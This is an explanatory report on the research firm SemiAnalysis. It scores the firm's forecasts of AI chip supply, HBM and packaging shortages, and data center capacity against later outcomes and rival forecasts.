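# SemiAnalysis's Forecasting Record on AI Chips, Data Centers and Spending

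## How SemiAnalysis makes its forecasts and how they can be checked

SemiAnalysis is a San Francisco research firm that forecasts how many AI chips the industry will make, when the data centers that house them will open, and how much companies will spend on both. Dylan Patel started it alone in 2020, as a blog. By mid-2026 it had 90 people, many of them engineers or former hedge fund staff, Patel said in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*. SemiAnalysis says it has more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers. A minority pay $500 a year and the rest read for free, according to Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026). Those payments are a fraction of the firm's revenue, which it expected to pass $100 million in 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. Most of the revenue comes from research and data for institutions. SemiAnalysis sells fourteen "institutional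 models", large sets of historical figures and forecasts, separately from the newsletter. Its clients include big cloud companies, chipmakers, hedge funds and government agencies.

These clients plan purchases and investments around the figures, so the accuracy of the figures matters. Nobody appears to have published a complete record of that accuracy. Compiling one requires checking the forecasts case by case, with some understanding of what the firm is counting.

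### From wafer to data center

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Its processor is made on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a contract manufacturer (usually TSMC, in Taiwan) prints many processors at once. The processor needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. Most leading accelerators need CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging the processor and memory side by side.

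Finished accelerators go into servers, servers into racks, and racks into a data center with enough electricity and cooling to run them. The largest data center owners, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, are called hyperscalers. Their spending on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. Chips make up 60–70% of data center capex, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, so a forecast of chip shipments can be used to estimate most of that spending.

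AI computing capacity depends on wafers, packaging and power, so whichever is scarcest limits the total. Extra wafers can't become usable chips without packaging, and those chips can't run without power.

### The accelerator model

According to the product page for its *Accelerator & HBM Model*, SemiAnalysis first estimates how many accelerators suppliers could build, based on foundry wafer starts, booked packaging capacity and memory makers' HBM plans. It separately tracks how many units of each product ship each quarter, then reconciles the two counts. A gap between them is an early sign of a shortage. The model covers more than 85 products from 22 vendors, assigns the chips to more than 60 buyers, and runs to 2030. The version that SemiAnalysis advertised in January 2026 stopped at 2027, so the longer-range forecasts have little track record.

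Stripped to its skeleton, the calculation looks like this:

- units = the smallest of three numbers: the accelerators that the available processors, packaging and HBM would each allow
- spending = units × average selling price (a supplier's revenue from a product divided by units sold)
- power = units × watts per accelerator

An invented example shows how errors carry through the forecast. Suppose TSMC packages 10,000 CoWoS wafers in a quarter, each with room for 20 accelerators, and processors and memory are plentiful. The forecaster assumes that 90% of the packages work (the yield) and that each accelerator sells for $30,000 and draws 1,500 watts. The first row below is the forecast, and the other rows are possible actual results.

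| Invented case | Accelerators | Spending | Power, computers alone | Error of the spending forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: 90% yield, $30,000 | 180,000 | $5.40 billion | 270 MW | |
| Yield is 80% | 160,000 | $4.80 billion | 240 MW | 12.5% too high |
| Price is $24,000 | 180,000 | $4.32 billion | 270 MW | 25% too high |
| Both | 160,000 | $3.84 billion | 240 MW | 41% too high |
| Yield is 80%, price is $33,750 | 160,000 | $5.40 billion | 240 MW | none |

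A yield error makes all three outputs wrong by the same proportion, while a price error affects only spending. In the last row, the yield and price errors cancel out and the spending forecast is exactly right, so checking spending alone would miss both errors. If memory makers supply enough HBM for only 150,000 finished accelerators, output is 150,000 at either yield.

Falling prices, more than falling volumes, drove the large cut SemiAnalysis made to its forecasts in November 2026, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026).

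### The data center model

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* covers more than 5,000 facilities individually, with history from 2017 and forecasts to 2032. It measures "critical IT power", the power available to the computers alone, excluding cooling and the rest of the site.

The firm's analysts follow each site through five stages, using different evidence at each. They learn of the land purchase from property records and permits. They then follow grading, foundations and steelwork through frequent satellite images, which software scans for changes. Once the shell is up, they estimate the site's planned capacity from the size of the roof, generator yard and cooling plant. Utility filings and public-records requests indicate when the power comes on. In the last stage, when the chips are installed, the firm checks the site against its own figures for accelerator shipments.

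The analysts estimate a delivery date by adding the operator's usual construction time to the observed start of construction. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI Power Crisis* (2026) describes forecasts made this way for six quarters ahead, which also use leases from data center landlords such as Digital Realty and Equinix as evidence. The method is weak when an operator has no history or is trying a new way of building, because there is no usual construction time to add.

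A site in New Jersey illustrates both SemiAnalysis's method and its weakness. The developer DataOne, which had no earlier data center in the United States, planned to deliver the first phase for the cloud company Nebius in four months. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis article (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), uses satellite images to show that the shell went up remarkably fast but the cooling fell behind. In October 2025 the roof had chillers for 25 MW, and in mid-December workers were still installing the second batch, although the developer's target for year-end was 100 MW. The investigation is good, but the article appeared in June 2026, so as published it explains a delay rather than forecasting one.

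SemiAnalysis's chip and data center models can be checked against each other because both estimate power. If the chips bound for one operator need 270 MW and its buildings can supply only 200 MW, some chips will sit idle, SemiAnalysis has missed a building, or one of the models is wrong. This is a real check because the evidence for chips and buildings comes from different places, but only SemiAnalysis and its clients can run it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the data center model is for sale and not public. Outsiders can use the research group Epoch AI's work as a free point of comparison. Its *Methodology* explains how its researchers date construction from satellite images, then count cooling units and fans to work out the power of the computers inside.

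### The scoring rule

A *forecast* is a dated statement about a quantity that nobody could know at the time. An *estimate* is a figure for something that already exists but is not public, such as the number of accelerators Google owns. An estimate may be accurate, but readers can't check it until the owner discloses the number. A *revision* is a change to a forecast before the outcome is known. It shows that the forecaster changed their mind, but doesn't yet show that the first number was wrong.

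Each case in the record therefore needs a date, a quantity, the forecast and the outcome. The score is

percentage error = (forecast − outcome) / outcome

so that a positive number means the forecast was too high. The scale is lopsided. A forecast of twice the outcome scores +100% and a forecast of half the outcome scores −50%, though many people would call these equally bad.

A forecast's error means little unless it is compared with the error of another forecast from the same date. That could be consensus (the average forecast of Wall Street analysts), the company's own guidance, or a continuation of the recent trend. If a forecaster predicted 130, consensus was 110 and the outcome was 150, the forecaster was 13% low and consensus was 27% low. Beating consensus may not show skill, because if the recent trend pointed to 140, extending it would have been only 7% low.

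SemiAnalysis does not always hold itself to this standard. In June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that the firm had "successfully predicted" how much power the cloud company CoreWeave would have running at the end of 2026. Their evidence was that the forecast equaled CoreWeave's own guidance, but the year had six months left, so the actual figure was not yet known.

### What outsiders cannot see

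Any judgment of the firm's accuracy rests on a small and biased sample. A newsletter subscription does not include the models, so the public sees only the forecasts that the firm chooses to release and those that clients or journalists pass on. Quarterly shipments of 85 products from 2027 to 2030 come to as many as 1,360 numbers, not counting forecasts of prices, memory or buildings. Even a firm with a mediocre record could fill an article with correct forecasts chosen from that many. The June 2026 article lists several of SemiAnalysis's successes, including a warning to clients about delays at the data center developer Core Scientific, but has no similar list of misses.

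Few of SemiAnalysis's forecasts include probabilities. The firm promises "the most realistic view" of revenue, cost and margin in its *Compliance Policies*, which in practice means a single number. If the outcome differs from that number by 15%, a reader cannot tell whether the analysts thought a miss of that size was likely or nearly impossible.

SemiAnalysis advertises *Core Research*, its weekly product for investors, as "built for people putting capital to work", so clients may trade on a forecast long before the public hears of it. Hyperscalers and suppliers also use the firm's figures in planning, and a buyer who reads that chip packaging will run short may order early and help cause the shortage.

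SemiAnalysis restricts its staff from trading in hundreds of chip and AI securities and issues no ratings or price targets. But it has more commercial ties than a typical newsletter. Many of the companies it writes about are paying clients, and Patel owns stakes in about 20 startups, Wallstreetcn reports. In 2026 the fund manager Tema ETFs announced an exclusive partnership with the firm. Tema ETFs' *Tema Launches Memory ETF (DISK) and Photonics & Optical ETF (LAZR)* presents the first two funds as bets on AI bottlenecks. One is a memory fund, and SemiAnalysis forecasts memory shortages. A limited partnership carrying SemiAnalysis's name also filed a notice with US securities regulators in July, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026).

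Wei Zhou, a former employee, alleges in a lawsuit that Patel asked for internal information about the cloud company Fluidstack to be used in SemiAnalysis research after Patel had raised money for Fluidstack, and that Zhou lost the job for refusing. Patel has countersued, saying that Zhou lost it over misconduct at work. Neither claim is about a doctored forecast. Patel answers the wider charge of favoritism by saying that Prime Intellect, another company in the portfolio, got only a Bronze in the firm's ranking of cloud providers, where Fluidstack got Gold.

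There is still a decent case for trusting the numbers, because clients can check some of them against their own records. Microsoft knows how many accelerators it received last quarter, a chipmaker knows what it shipped, and a developer knows which of its buildings have power. If SemiAnalysis kept getting its clients' own figures wrong, it would have trouble selling them figures about other companies. This is a stricter test than most Wall Street research faces, because the figures cover individual products and sites. But clients can check past figures far more easily than forecasts, and they seldom publish what they find. The firm's fivefold revenue growth may reflect satisfied customers, but it could also reflect a boom in demand for AI data.

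Praise from a company does not seem to soften SemiAnalysis's coverage of it. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised SemiAnalysis on stage, and several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to The Information's profile *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*.

### How far off was everyone else?

Two reviews from 2026 give a sense of the competition, although neither grades SemiAnalysis by name. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies went back over forecasts from 2023 and 2024, its own and other people's, and gave the verdict in the title: *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (2026). Bajarin is careful to keep outcomes apart from revisions. Three of the forecasts have a settled outcome on a like-for-like basis:

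| Forecast | Made | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World chip sales, 2024 | January 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | +2.3% |
| World chip sales, 2025 | January 2024 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | −9.8% |
| Memory sales, 2024 | Late 2023 | $130 billion | $165 billion | −21% |

(Bajarin divides by the forecast in the two low cases, and so puts the misses at 10.8% and 27%.)

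The more dramatic numbers in the review mostly come from comparing earlier forecasts with later ones. In August 2023, one forecaster expected CoWoS capacity of 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025; by January 2025, a later model projected more than 80,000 for the end of that year. A May 2024 model put worldwide data center capex at $500 billion in 2027, and Creative Strategies now expects $1.18 trillion from seven companies alone. The earlier forecasts may well prove far too low, but 2027 has not happened yet. Forecasters did overestimate how quickly companies would put AI to work. One survey of technology chiefs pointed to nearly universal use by the end of 2024, while later surveys found that 30% of firms had AI in production that year.

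The second review, by the consultancy Cortex Advisory, appeared as TechSoda's *Grading 7 Semiconductor Predictions 6 Months Later*. Of seven predictions from late 2025 with a number and a date, it marks five as hits, one as a miss and one as open. The miss was by Goldman Sachs, which cut its estimate of the 2026 HBM market by 13% in July 2025 because it expected prices to fall. The memory industry then had a very strong first quarter. The sample is tiny and the marking is loose. Cortex counts TSMC's capex guidance as an outcome, and it fails Goldman on quarterly revenue for all DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM, before the year's HBM total was known. Still, the one miss it marked was a bearish forecast, which matches the pattern Bajarin found in a different set of forecasts.

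Consensus forecasts tended to be too low in these years, which makes a bullish forecaster hard to judge. Adding an arbitrary 25% to the late-2023 memory forecast of $130 billion gives $162.5 billion, which is within 2% of the actual figure and requires no knowledge of the memory market. The same adjustment to the forecast for 2025 chip sales overshoots by 13%, so optimism alone did not always produce an accurate number. SemiAnalysis could have beaten consensus through better evidence or through general optimism, and the headline totals are not enough to tell which. Predictions that optimism alone can't get right are a better test, such as which supplier will lose share, which building will open late, or when a price will fall.

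## Chip supply: packaging, memory and accelerator shipments

SemiAnalysis regularly forecasts which part of the chip supply chain will run short next and which suppliers will lose business. Five such forecasts, made between July 2023 and March 2026, are public in enough detail to compare with later events.

### The packaging shortage of 2023

In mid-2023 AI companies could not buy enough of Nvidia's H100, then its best accelerator. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, blamed shortages of HBM and especially CoWoS packaging. Processors were plentiful because demand for PC and phone chips had slumped, leaving more than 30% of the relevant TSMC production lines idle. Nvidia was ordering processors early and storing them at TSMC until the packaging lines could take them. CoWoS and HBM had little spare capacity because AI chips already used most of the supply of both.

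In the July 5 article, SemiAnalysis predicted that the H100 would stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024 and that Nvidia would raise shipments to more than 400,000 a quarter. Three weeks later, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) wrote in a follow-up on equipment suppliers that a packaging shortage would keep GPUs scarce through the second quarter of 2024.

SemiAnalysis correctly identified packaging as the bottleneck but probably underestimated how long the shortage would last. In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told Nikkei Asia that the shortage would last about 18 months, until roughly March 2025. Packaging was still the tightest constraint in 2025, according to TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. If SemiAnalysis meant that the shortage would end in June 2024, its forecast was nine to eighteen months too early.

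3D InCites (2023) reported the CoWoS shortage in the same month as SemiAnalysis, along with a TSMC plan to raise capacity from 8,000 wafers a month to 11,000 by the end of 2023 and 14,500–16,600 by the end of 2024. The research firm TrendForce expected 12,000 by the end of 2023, according to I-Connect007's *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips*. SemiAnalysis kept its own capacity figures for subscribers, so outsiders can't tell whether they were more accurate.

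Nvidia doesn't publish unit sales, so its revenue is the closest check on the figure of 400,000 H100s a quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, that many would bring in $10 billion a quarter. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2024. Its annual data center revenue rose from $47.5 billion in that fiscal year to $115.2 billion in the next. These totals are consistent with 400,000 H100s a quarter, but also with 300,000 or 600,000, because they include other accelerators and networking equipment.

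The article's clearest error was about Micron, the smallest of the three HBM makers. SemiAnalysis estimated that SK hynix had over 95% of the market for HBM3, the newest generation then on sale. Micron was a generation behind but told investors it would skip ahead to the next version, HBM3E, and ship it in volume from early 2024. Patel and colleagues found this "hard to believe" because Micron was still struggling to make the best grade of its older memory. In February 2024, Micron announced volume production of HBM3E for Nvidia's H200.

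### The Blackwell delay of 2024

On August 2, 2024, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of accelerators, by at least three months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Design flaw discovery set to delay launch of Nvidia's new Blackwell GPUs* (2024). Early press coverage included much of the story. The flaw involved the piece of silicon that connects Blackwell's two processors, according to an update posted on TechPowerUp. A press report quoted in the forum thread *Why the Blackwell delay?* added that mass production had slipped from the third quarter to the fourth and that Nvidia might make a single-processor version.

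SemiAnalysis published its account that Sunday. *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked* (Patel, Chu and Nishball, 2024) said that on July 22 the firm had told buyers of its accelerator model about the effect on Nvidia's volumes and revenue. If so, those clients had the news 11 days before The Information's readers.

For everyone else, the article mainly added an explanation. TSMC's older form of CoWoS mounts the processors and memory on one slab of silicon, but silicon is brittle and the slab had reached its practical size limit. Blackwell was the first high-volume chip to use a new form, CoWoS-L, which replaces the slab with a softer organic layer and embeds small silicon bridges in it to carry the fastest signals. The materials expand at different rates when heated, so the package can warp. The bridge between the two processors also needs very precise placement, since it carries 10 terabytes a second.

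Patel and colleagues reported, as rumor, that Nvidia had to redesign the bridges and the top layers of wiring on the processor. They also pointed out that TSMC had built most of its packaging lines for the older method and was still converting them, a problem that no redesign would fix.

From this, SemiAnalysis predicted that total volumes would be affected more than the date of the first shipments, and that volumes would be reduced through the first half of 2025. It expected Nvidia to sell more of its older Hopper chips to fill part of the gap, reserve its scarce Blackwell packages for large rack systems, and "effectively" cancel the ordinary eight-GPU servers after small early volumes. A cheaper, single-processor chip called the B200A would replace them.

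Nvidia confirmed part of the diagnosis at the end of August, when it said it had changed the Blackwell mask, the stencil used to print the processor, to improve yield (APH Networks, *Nvidia addresses significant Blackwell yield issues, production ramps in Q4*). This is consistent with the rumored wiring change, but Nvidia did not mention warping or bridges in the statement. It expected "several billion dollars" of Blackwell revenue in its fiscal fourth quarter, which runs from November to January.

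Nvidia's first 72-GPU racks were only about a month late. Nvidia had planned to ship them in early November, then delayed them to January, and later moved the date up to the first week of December, according to Culpium's *Nvidia's Blackwell Back on Track*. SemiAnalysis was therefore right that the first shipments would be affected least.

The volume forecast is harder to judge. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter, well above "several billion". But at $30,000 or more per GPU, that is fewer than 370,000 GPUs, and Patel and colleagues had put the original goal at over a million a quarter. Shipments started slowly, but because they gave no date for that goal, it is unclear how much of the shortfall the flaw caused.

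The product forecast was wrong. Eight-GPU B200 servers were a significant product, and Google and Amazon both launched cloud services on them in the first half of 2025. Nvidia never launched a chip called B200A. It may have planned to in August 2024 and dropped the plan once yields improved, in which case SemiAnalysis reported the plan correctly. Even then, anyone who had ordered parts for B200A servers would have been left with parts for a product that never launched.

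### Huawei's memory stockpile

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 of them in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the advanced 910C. It forecast a fall to 250,000–300,000 910Cs in 2026 unless China got more foreign memory.

The reasoning depends on two stockpiles. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Chinese companies had also bought 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 7 million from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US HBM controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could replace the TSMC dies, but the Chinese memory maker CXMT had barely started on HBM and would make about 2 million stacks in 2026.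 That is enough for 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which need eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make over 5 million chips with unlimited HBM.

SemiAnalysis had changed its view of what limited Huawei. Earlier in 2025 it had calculated that the TSMC dies were enough for 1.85 million Ascends across 2024 and 2025. The September figures for those years total 1.31 million, 29% fewer.

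Even if all of those 1.31 million chips used eight memory stacks each, they would need 10.5 million of the 13 million stacks, leaving 2.5 million unaccounted for. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, may have taken the rest. If Huawei kept them, it could make about 310,000 more 910Cs, which would roughly double the forecast for 2026.

Outside estimates differ by more than that. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends that year, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's figure. Patel and colleagues called a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis counted chips built on stockpiled TSMC dies.

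The stockpiles were real. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs and found TSMC processors and older memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). But a teardown can't show how many more parts Huawei had stockpiled.

Zlatev (2025), in *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, gave a figure of about a million 910Cs for 2026. If that proved correct, the SemiAnalysis forecast would be 70–75% too low. Epoch AI agrees with SemiAnalysis that HBM is Huawei's key bottleneck, but that doesn't settle how many chips Huawei will make. Huawei has published no count and has since moved on to a newer chip, the Ascend 950, so it may never be possible to score a forecast made in 910Cs precisely. The September article's forecast is best treated as a well-argued estimate that is uncertain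 by several hundred thousand chips.

### Was Micron out of Rubin?

Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, the successors to Blackwell, use a new generation of memory called HBM4. In early February 2026 SemiAnalysis told clients that Micron would supply none of it in the first year, according to SemiMedia (2026). In late 2025 Nvidia had tentatively allotted Micron about a fifth of its HBM4 orders, according to a Korean newspaper report cited in TrendForce's *Micron Dismisses Sidelined Rumors, Confirms HBM4 Shipping a Quarter Early* (2026).

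| Supplier | Nvidia's reported tentative HBM4 split, late 2025 | SemiAnalysis forecast for Rubin's first year |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | mid-50s % | about 70% |
| Samsung | mid-20s % | about 30% |
| Micron | about 20% | 0% |

SemiAnalysis argued that Micron's memory samples were too slow for Nvidia, which wanted each connection to carry more than 11 gigabits a second, well above the industry standard. It attributed the shortfall to the design of the base die, the control chip at the bottom of the memory stack, and to Micron's slow adoption of newer manufacturing processes.

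Micron's finance chief, Mark Murphy, responded on February 11, complaining of "inaccurate reports" and saying that Micron was already shipping HBM4 in volume, a quarter ahead of schedule, at over 11 gigabits a second. Murphy didn't name the customers, but observers widely assumed Nvidia was one (fnnews, 2026). SemiAnalysis kept its view two weeks later, when Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) wrote in *Vera Rubin* that Micron was "effectively out of the picture for Rubin HBM4".

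On March 16 Micron (2026) announced volume shipments of HBM4 "designed for NVIDIA Vera Rubin". That wording doesn't show that the memory had passed Nvidia's tests, and the quoted speed came from Micron's own testing and trials on a customer's test hardware. Stronger evidence came in May, when Manish Bhatia, Micron's head of operations, told an investor conference that shipments for Vera Rubin had begun in March and were ramping up, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron has an obvious interest in saying so, but executives who falsely claim shipments to a named customer risk shareholder lawsuits.

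The forecast of zero was therefore almost certainly wrong, but neither Micron nor Nvidia has published Micron's actual share, so the size of the error is unknown. SemiAnalysis missed by 20 percentage points if Micron kept its tentative share, and by 2 if that share fell to 2%. Percentage error can't distinguish these cases, because a forecast of zero scores −100% whether the true share was 1% or 20%. The phrase "effectively out of the picture" would fairly describe a 2% share but not a 20% share.

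SemiAnalysis has publicly doubted Micron's shipping plans for two generations of HBM, and both times Micron later announced volume shipments on schedule or early. Two cases are a small sample, but readers should probably discount SemiAnalysis's next doubt about Micron's HBM plans. Both errors were pessimistic, so they don't fit the idea that SemiAnalysis expects everything to go well.

### Memory and logic run short in 2026

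By early 2026 SemiAnalysis thought the main limit on AI computing had moved again, from packaging and power to the chips. In February, *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) predicted that the memory shortage would get worse and that prices were nowhere near their peak. In March, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that advanced processors were also in short supply and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027.

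HBM and ordinary memory are made on the same kind of wafer, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise further after that. The ratio is high partly because vertical wires running through the stack and a very wide connection to the processor take up space on each HBM chip. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. For illustration, if each of 12 layers had a 98% chance of surviving, only about 78% of stacks would work. Some of those working stacks would still be too slow to meet Nvidia's requirements.

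Growth in AI therefore reduces the supply of memory for everything else. If memory makers move 100,000 wafers a month from ordinary memory to HBM, they lose 100,000 wafers' worth of ordinary memory and gain only as many bits of HBM as 33,000 ordinary wafers would hold. SiliconANGLE (2026) puts the loss at 300,000 wafers or more, but this wrongly multiplies the loss by three instead of dividing the gain by three. New factories take years to build, and the large ones under construction would not add much supply until mid-2027 at the earliest.

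The argument about processors concerns N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer manufacturing process. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main accelerators to N3 at about the same time, while phones and PCs were still using it. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not expand N3 output quickly because it had run out of factory floor space for new machines. Processors had replaced packaging, the bottleneck in 2023, as the tighter constraint. The packaging shortage was easing, and TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of processors could use.

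AI chip designers can outbid many other customers for advanced logic, but few for memory. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, moving a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would allow some 700,000 more Rubin GPUs, though each would still need HBM. The forecast is therefore more convincing on memory than on logic.

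It is also the half with better evidence so far. Micron's revenue for June to August 2026 was $54.2 billion, almost five times the figure a year earlier, and its gross margin reached 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). Revenue rose faster than even Micron expected. Its guidance for the previous quarter was $33.5 billion, and actual revenue was about $41.5 billion. But by February 2026 trade publications were also predicting a worsening memory shortage, so the forecast was hardly contrarian. Patel and colleagues say they had been warning of the shortage since late 2024, which would be more impressive, but the opening of *Memory Mania* makes this claim without giving the earlier numbers.

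Chiam and colleagues correctly predicted that AI chip companies would have to pay more for HBM when they negotiated contracts for 2027. Enthusiasm about AI alone would not have led to this prediction, which rested on the price of ordinary memory. That memory had become so expensive that it earned makers about as much as HBM, so they no longer had a reason to switch more wafers to HBM. By the end of September, Micron had signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM at sharply higher prices, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), a Korean report on its results.

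CoWoS has also gone roughly as forecast. TechSoda reports that TrendForce projected the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

The main claim, about 2027, is still unresolved. Micron expects supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028, but it sells memory and benefits when buyers believe that. SemiAnalysis has since become less bullish, and it cut its accelerator forecasts in November 2026, according to 456X Semi-AI. High memory prices also don't show that power is plentiful, because memory and power can both run short at once. Chips will be the tighter limit only if enough data centers open on time to use them.

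## Data center capacity, cluster sizes and training compute

In March 2024 SemiAnalysis thought that data centers, more than chips, would hold AI back. Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros (2024), in *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, forecast that the world would need 96 GW of critical IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, with about 40 GW of it for AI. Annual growth would rise to 25%, from 12–15% before. The International Energy Agency's forecast for AI in 2026 was much lower, equivalent to about 10 GW.

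The 96 GW total came mainly from forecast chip shipments. Patel and colleagues counted each H100 as 1,389 watts, with 700 for the chip itself and the rest for its share of the server, networking and storage. At that rate, a cluster of 20,480 GPUs needs 28.4 MW. The total is therefore a forecast of the power the installed computers would need, and they warned that data centers might not be built fast enough to supply it.

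The closest comparison for SemiAnalysis's forecast comes from the property firm JLL, which expected the industry to add nearly 100 GW between 2026 and 2030, roughly doubling its capacity, according to Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook* (2026). That implies about 100 GW at the start of 2026 and, at JLL's average pace, 120 GW a year later. If JLL counts only the power used by computers, the forecast was about 20% too low. If it counts whole sites, and a site draws 1.3 times as much power as its computers, the comparable figure is 92 GW and the forecast was 4% too high. Extending the old growth rate would have given only 69–75 GW, so SemiAnalysis was closer than the trend under either definition.

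A later SemiAnalysis article casts doubt on the starting figure. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), published in October 2026, described 50 GW as essentially the whole world market through 2024. The earlier article put the world total at 49 GW in 2023, and its growth rate would have given 61 GW for 2024. Either the later remark was imprecise or SemiAnalysis has changed what it counts.

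### The dispute over delays in 2026

The research firm Sightline Climate tracks 777 data centers of more than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. In February 2026 it warned that 30–50% of the capacity due that year would probably be late. Sightline Climate (2026) found that developers planned to open at least 16 GW across some 140 projects, but only about 5 GW was under construction. Construction had not begun on the other 11 GW, and a large data center usually takes 12–18 months to build. Developers of a quarter of the projects had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

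The 30–50% range was an extrapolation from 2025. That year, 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects quietly moved their opening dates, according to Sightline, quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026). Even if half of the 16 GW slipped, 8 GW would still open, compared with nearly 6 GW in 2025. A Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track for a record (*Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). By April, headlines had turned this range into a claim that half of all US data centers were being delayed or canceled.

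In SemiAnalysis's June reply, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that their forecast of year-end capacity in North America had changed over the previous six months by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build for themselves and by less than 5% for leased sites.

The two firms counted different projects. Sightline's list starts with announcements made in 2024, and Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that it mostly captures big, well-publicized projects. By their count, two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction at their own US sites. SemiAnalysis also treats a new project as speculative until the developer has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. Until then, it places the project in 2028 or later in its model, whatever date the developer gives.

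The developer of Data City, a planned 5 GW campus, promised 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images show no work on the site. SemiAnalysis never expected the 300 MW, so it doesn't have to revise its forecast, unlike anyone who accepted the developer's date.

Knuhtsen and colleagues blame the alarming headlines on "vibe-coded" trackers that take press releases at face value. This is unfair to Sightline, which doubted the announced projects for much the same reason. SemiAnalysis seems to be more pessimistic about them than Sightline. The US version of Sightline's figures had 12 GW due in 2026, of which 5 GW was under construction. If the other 7 GW all slips, as SemiAnalysis's rule would suggest, 58% of the listed capacity will be late.

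SemiAnalysis is probably right that its own list is better, but a forecast that changes by 1% in six months only shows that its analysts saw little reason to revise it. Serious delays can appear late, as they did with the cooling at the Nebius site in New Jersey. A small net change can also hide large offsetting ones, such as a 200 MW drop at one site and a 200 MW gain at another. The article gives the size of the revisions but not the forecasts, so outsiders can't score them at year-end.

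In a public forecast from the same month, SemiAnalysis' *US Grid Constraints* projected that the United States would add 21 GW of data center capacity in 2026, apparently counting whole sites. That is nearly twice the total on Sightline's US list, and it can be checked in 2027.

Since then, other firms have mostly published more forecasts. Only half of the US capacity planned for 2026 was under construction in June, according to the bank Jefferies, cited in ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026). In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited the 30–50% estimate to a firm called Currence, but the figures of 777 sites, 16 GW and 5 GW are the same as those from February. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had predicted only 50–60%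 of planned capacity would come online.

The property firm CBRE, which counts finished buildings, found 10.9 GW of capacity in the main rental markets in the first half of 2026, with 1.4% vacant (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*). The low vacancy rate shows that tenants were taking the space that opened, but not how much of it opened on time.

### Denton, New Mexico and CoreWeave

SemiAnalysis's best-documented success concerns Core Scientific's campus for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific first planned to start delivering capacity by mid-2025, then promised 250 MW by the end of the year. A satellite image from October 29 showed several Denton buildings with no chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they promptly warned clients that CoreWeave would be affected. On November 10, CoreWeave cut its 2025 revenue guidance and blamed a delay at an outside developer.

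The warning was specific, correct and contrary to the companies' public schedule, so general optimism about AI can't explain it. But clients had at most 12 days before CoreWeave's announcement, and Core Scientific had already pushed its dates back. That much notice is very useful to a trader but less useful to someone planning where to put chips in two years' time.

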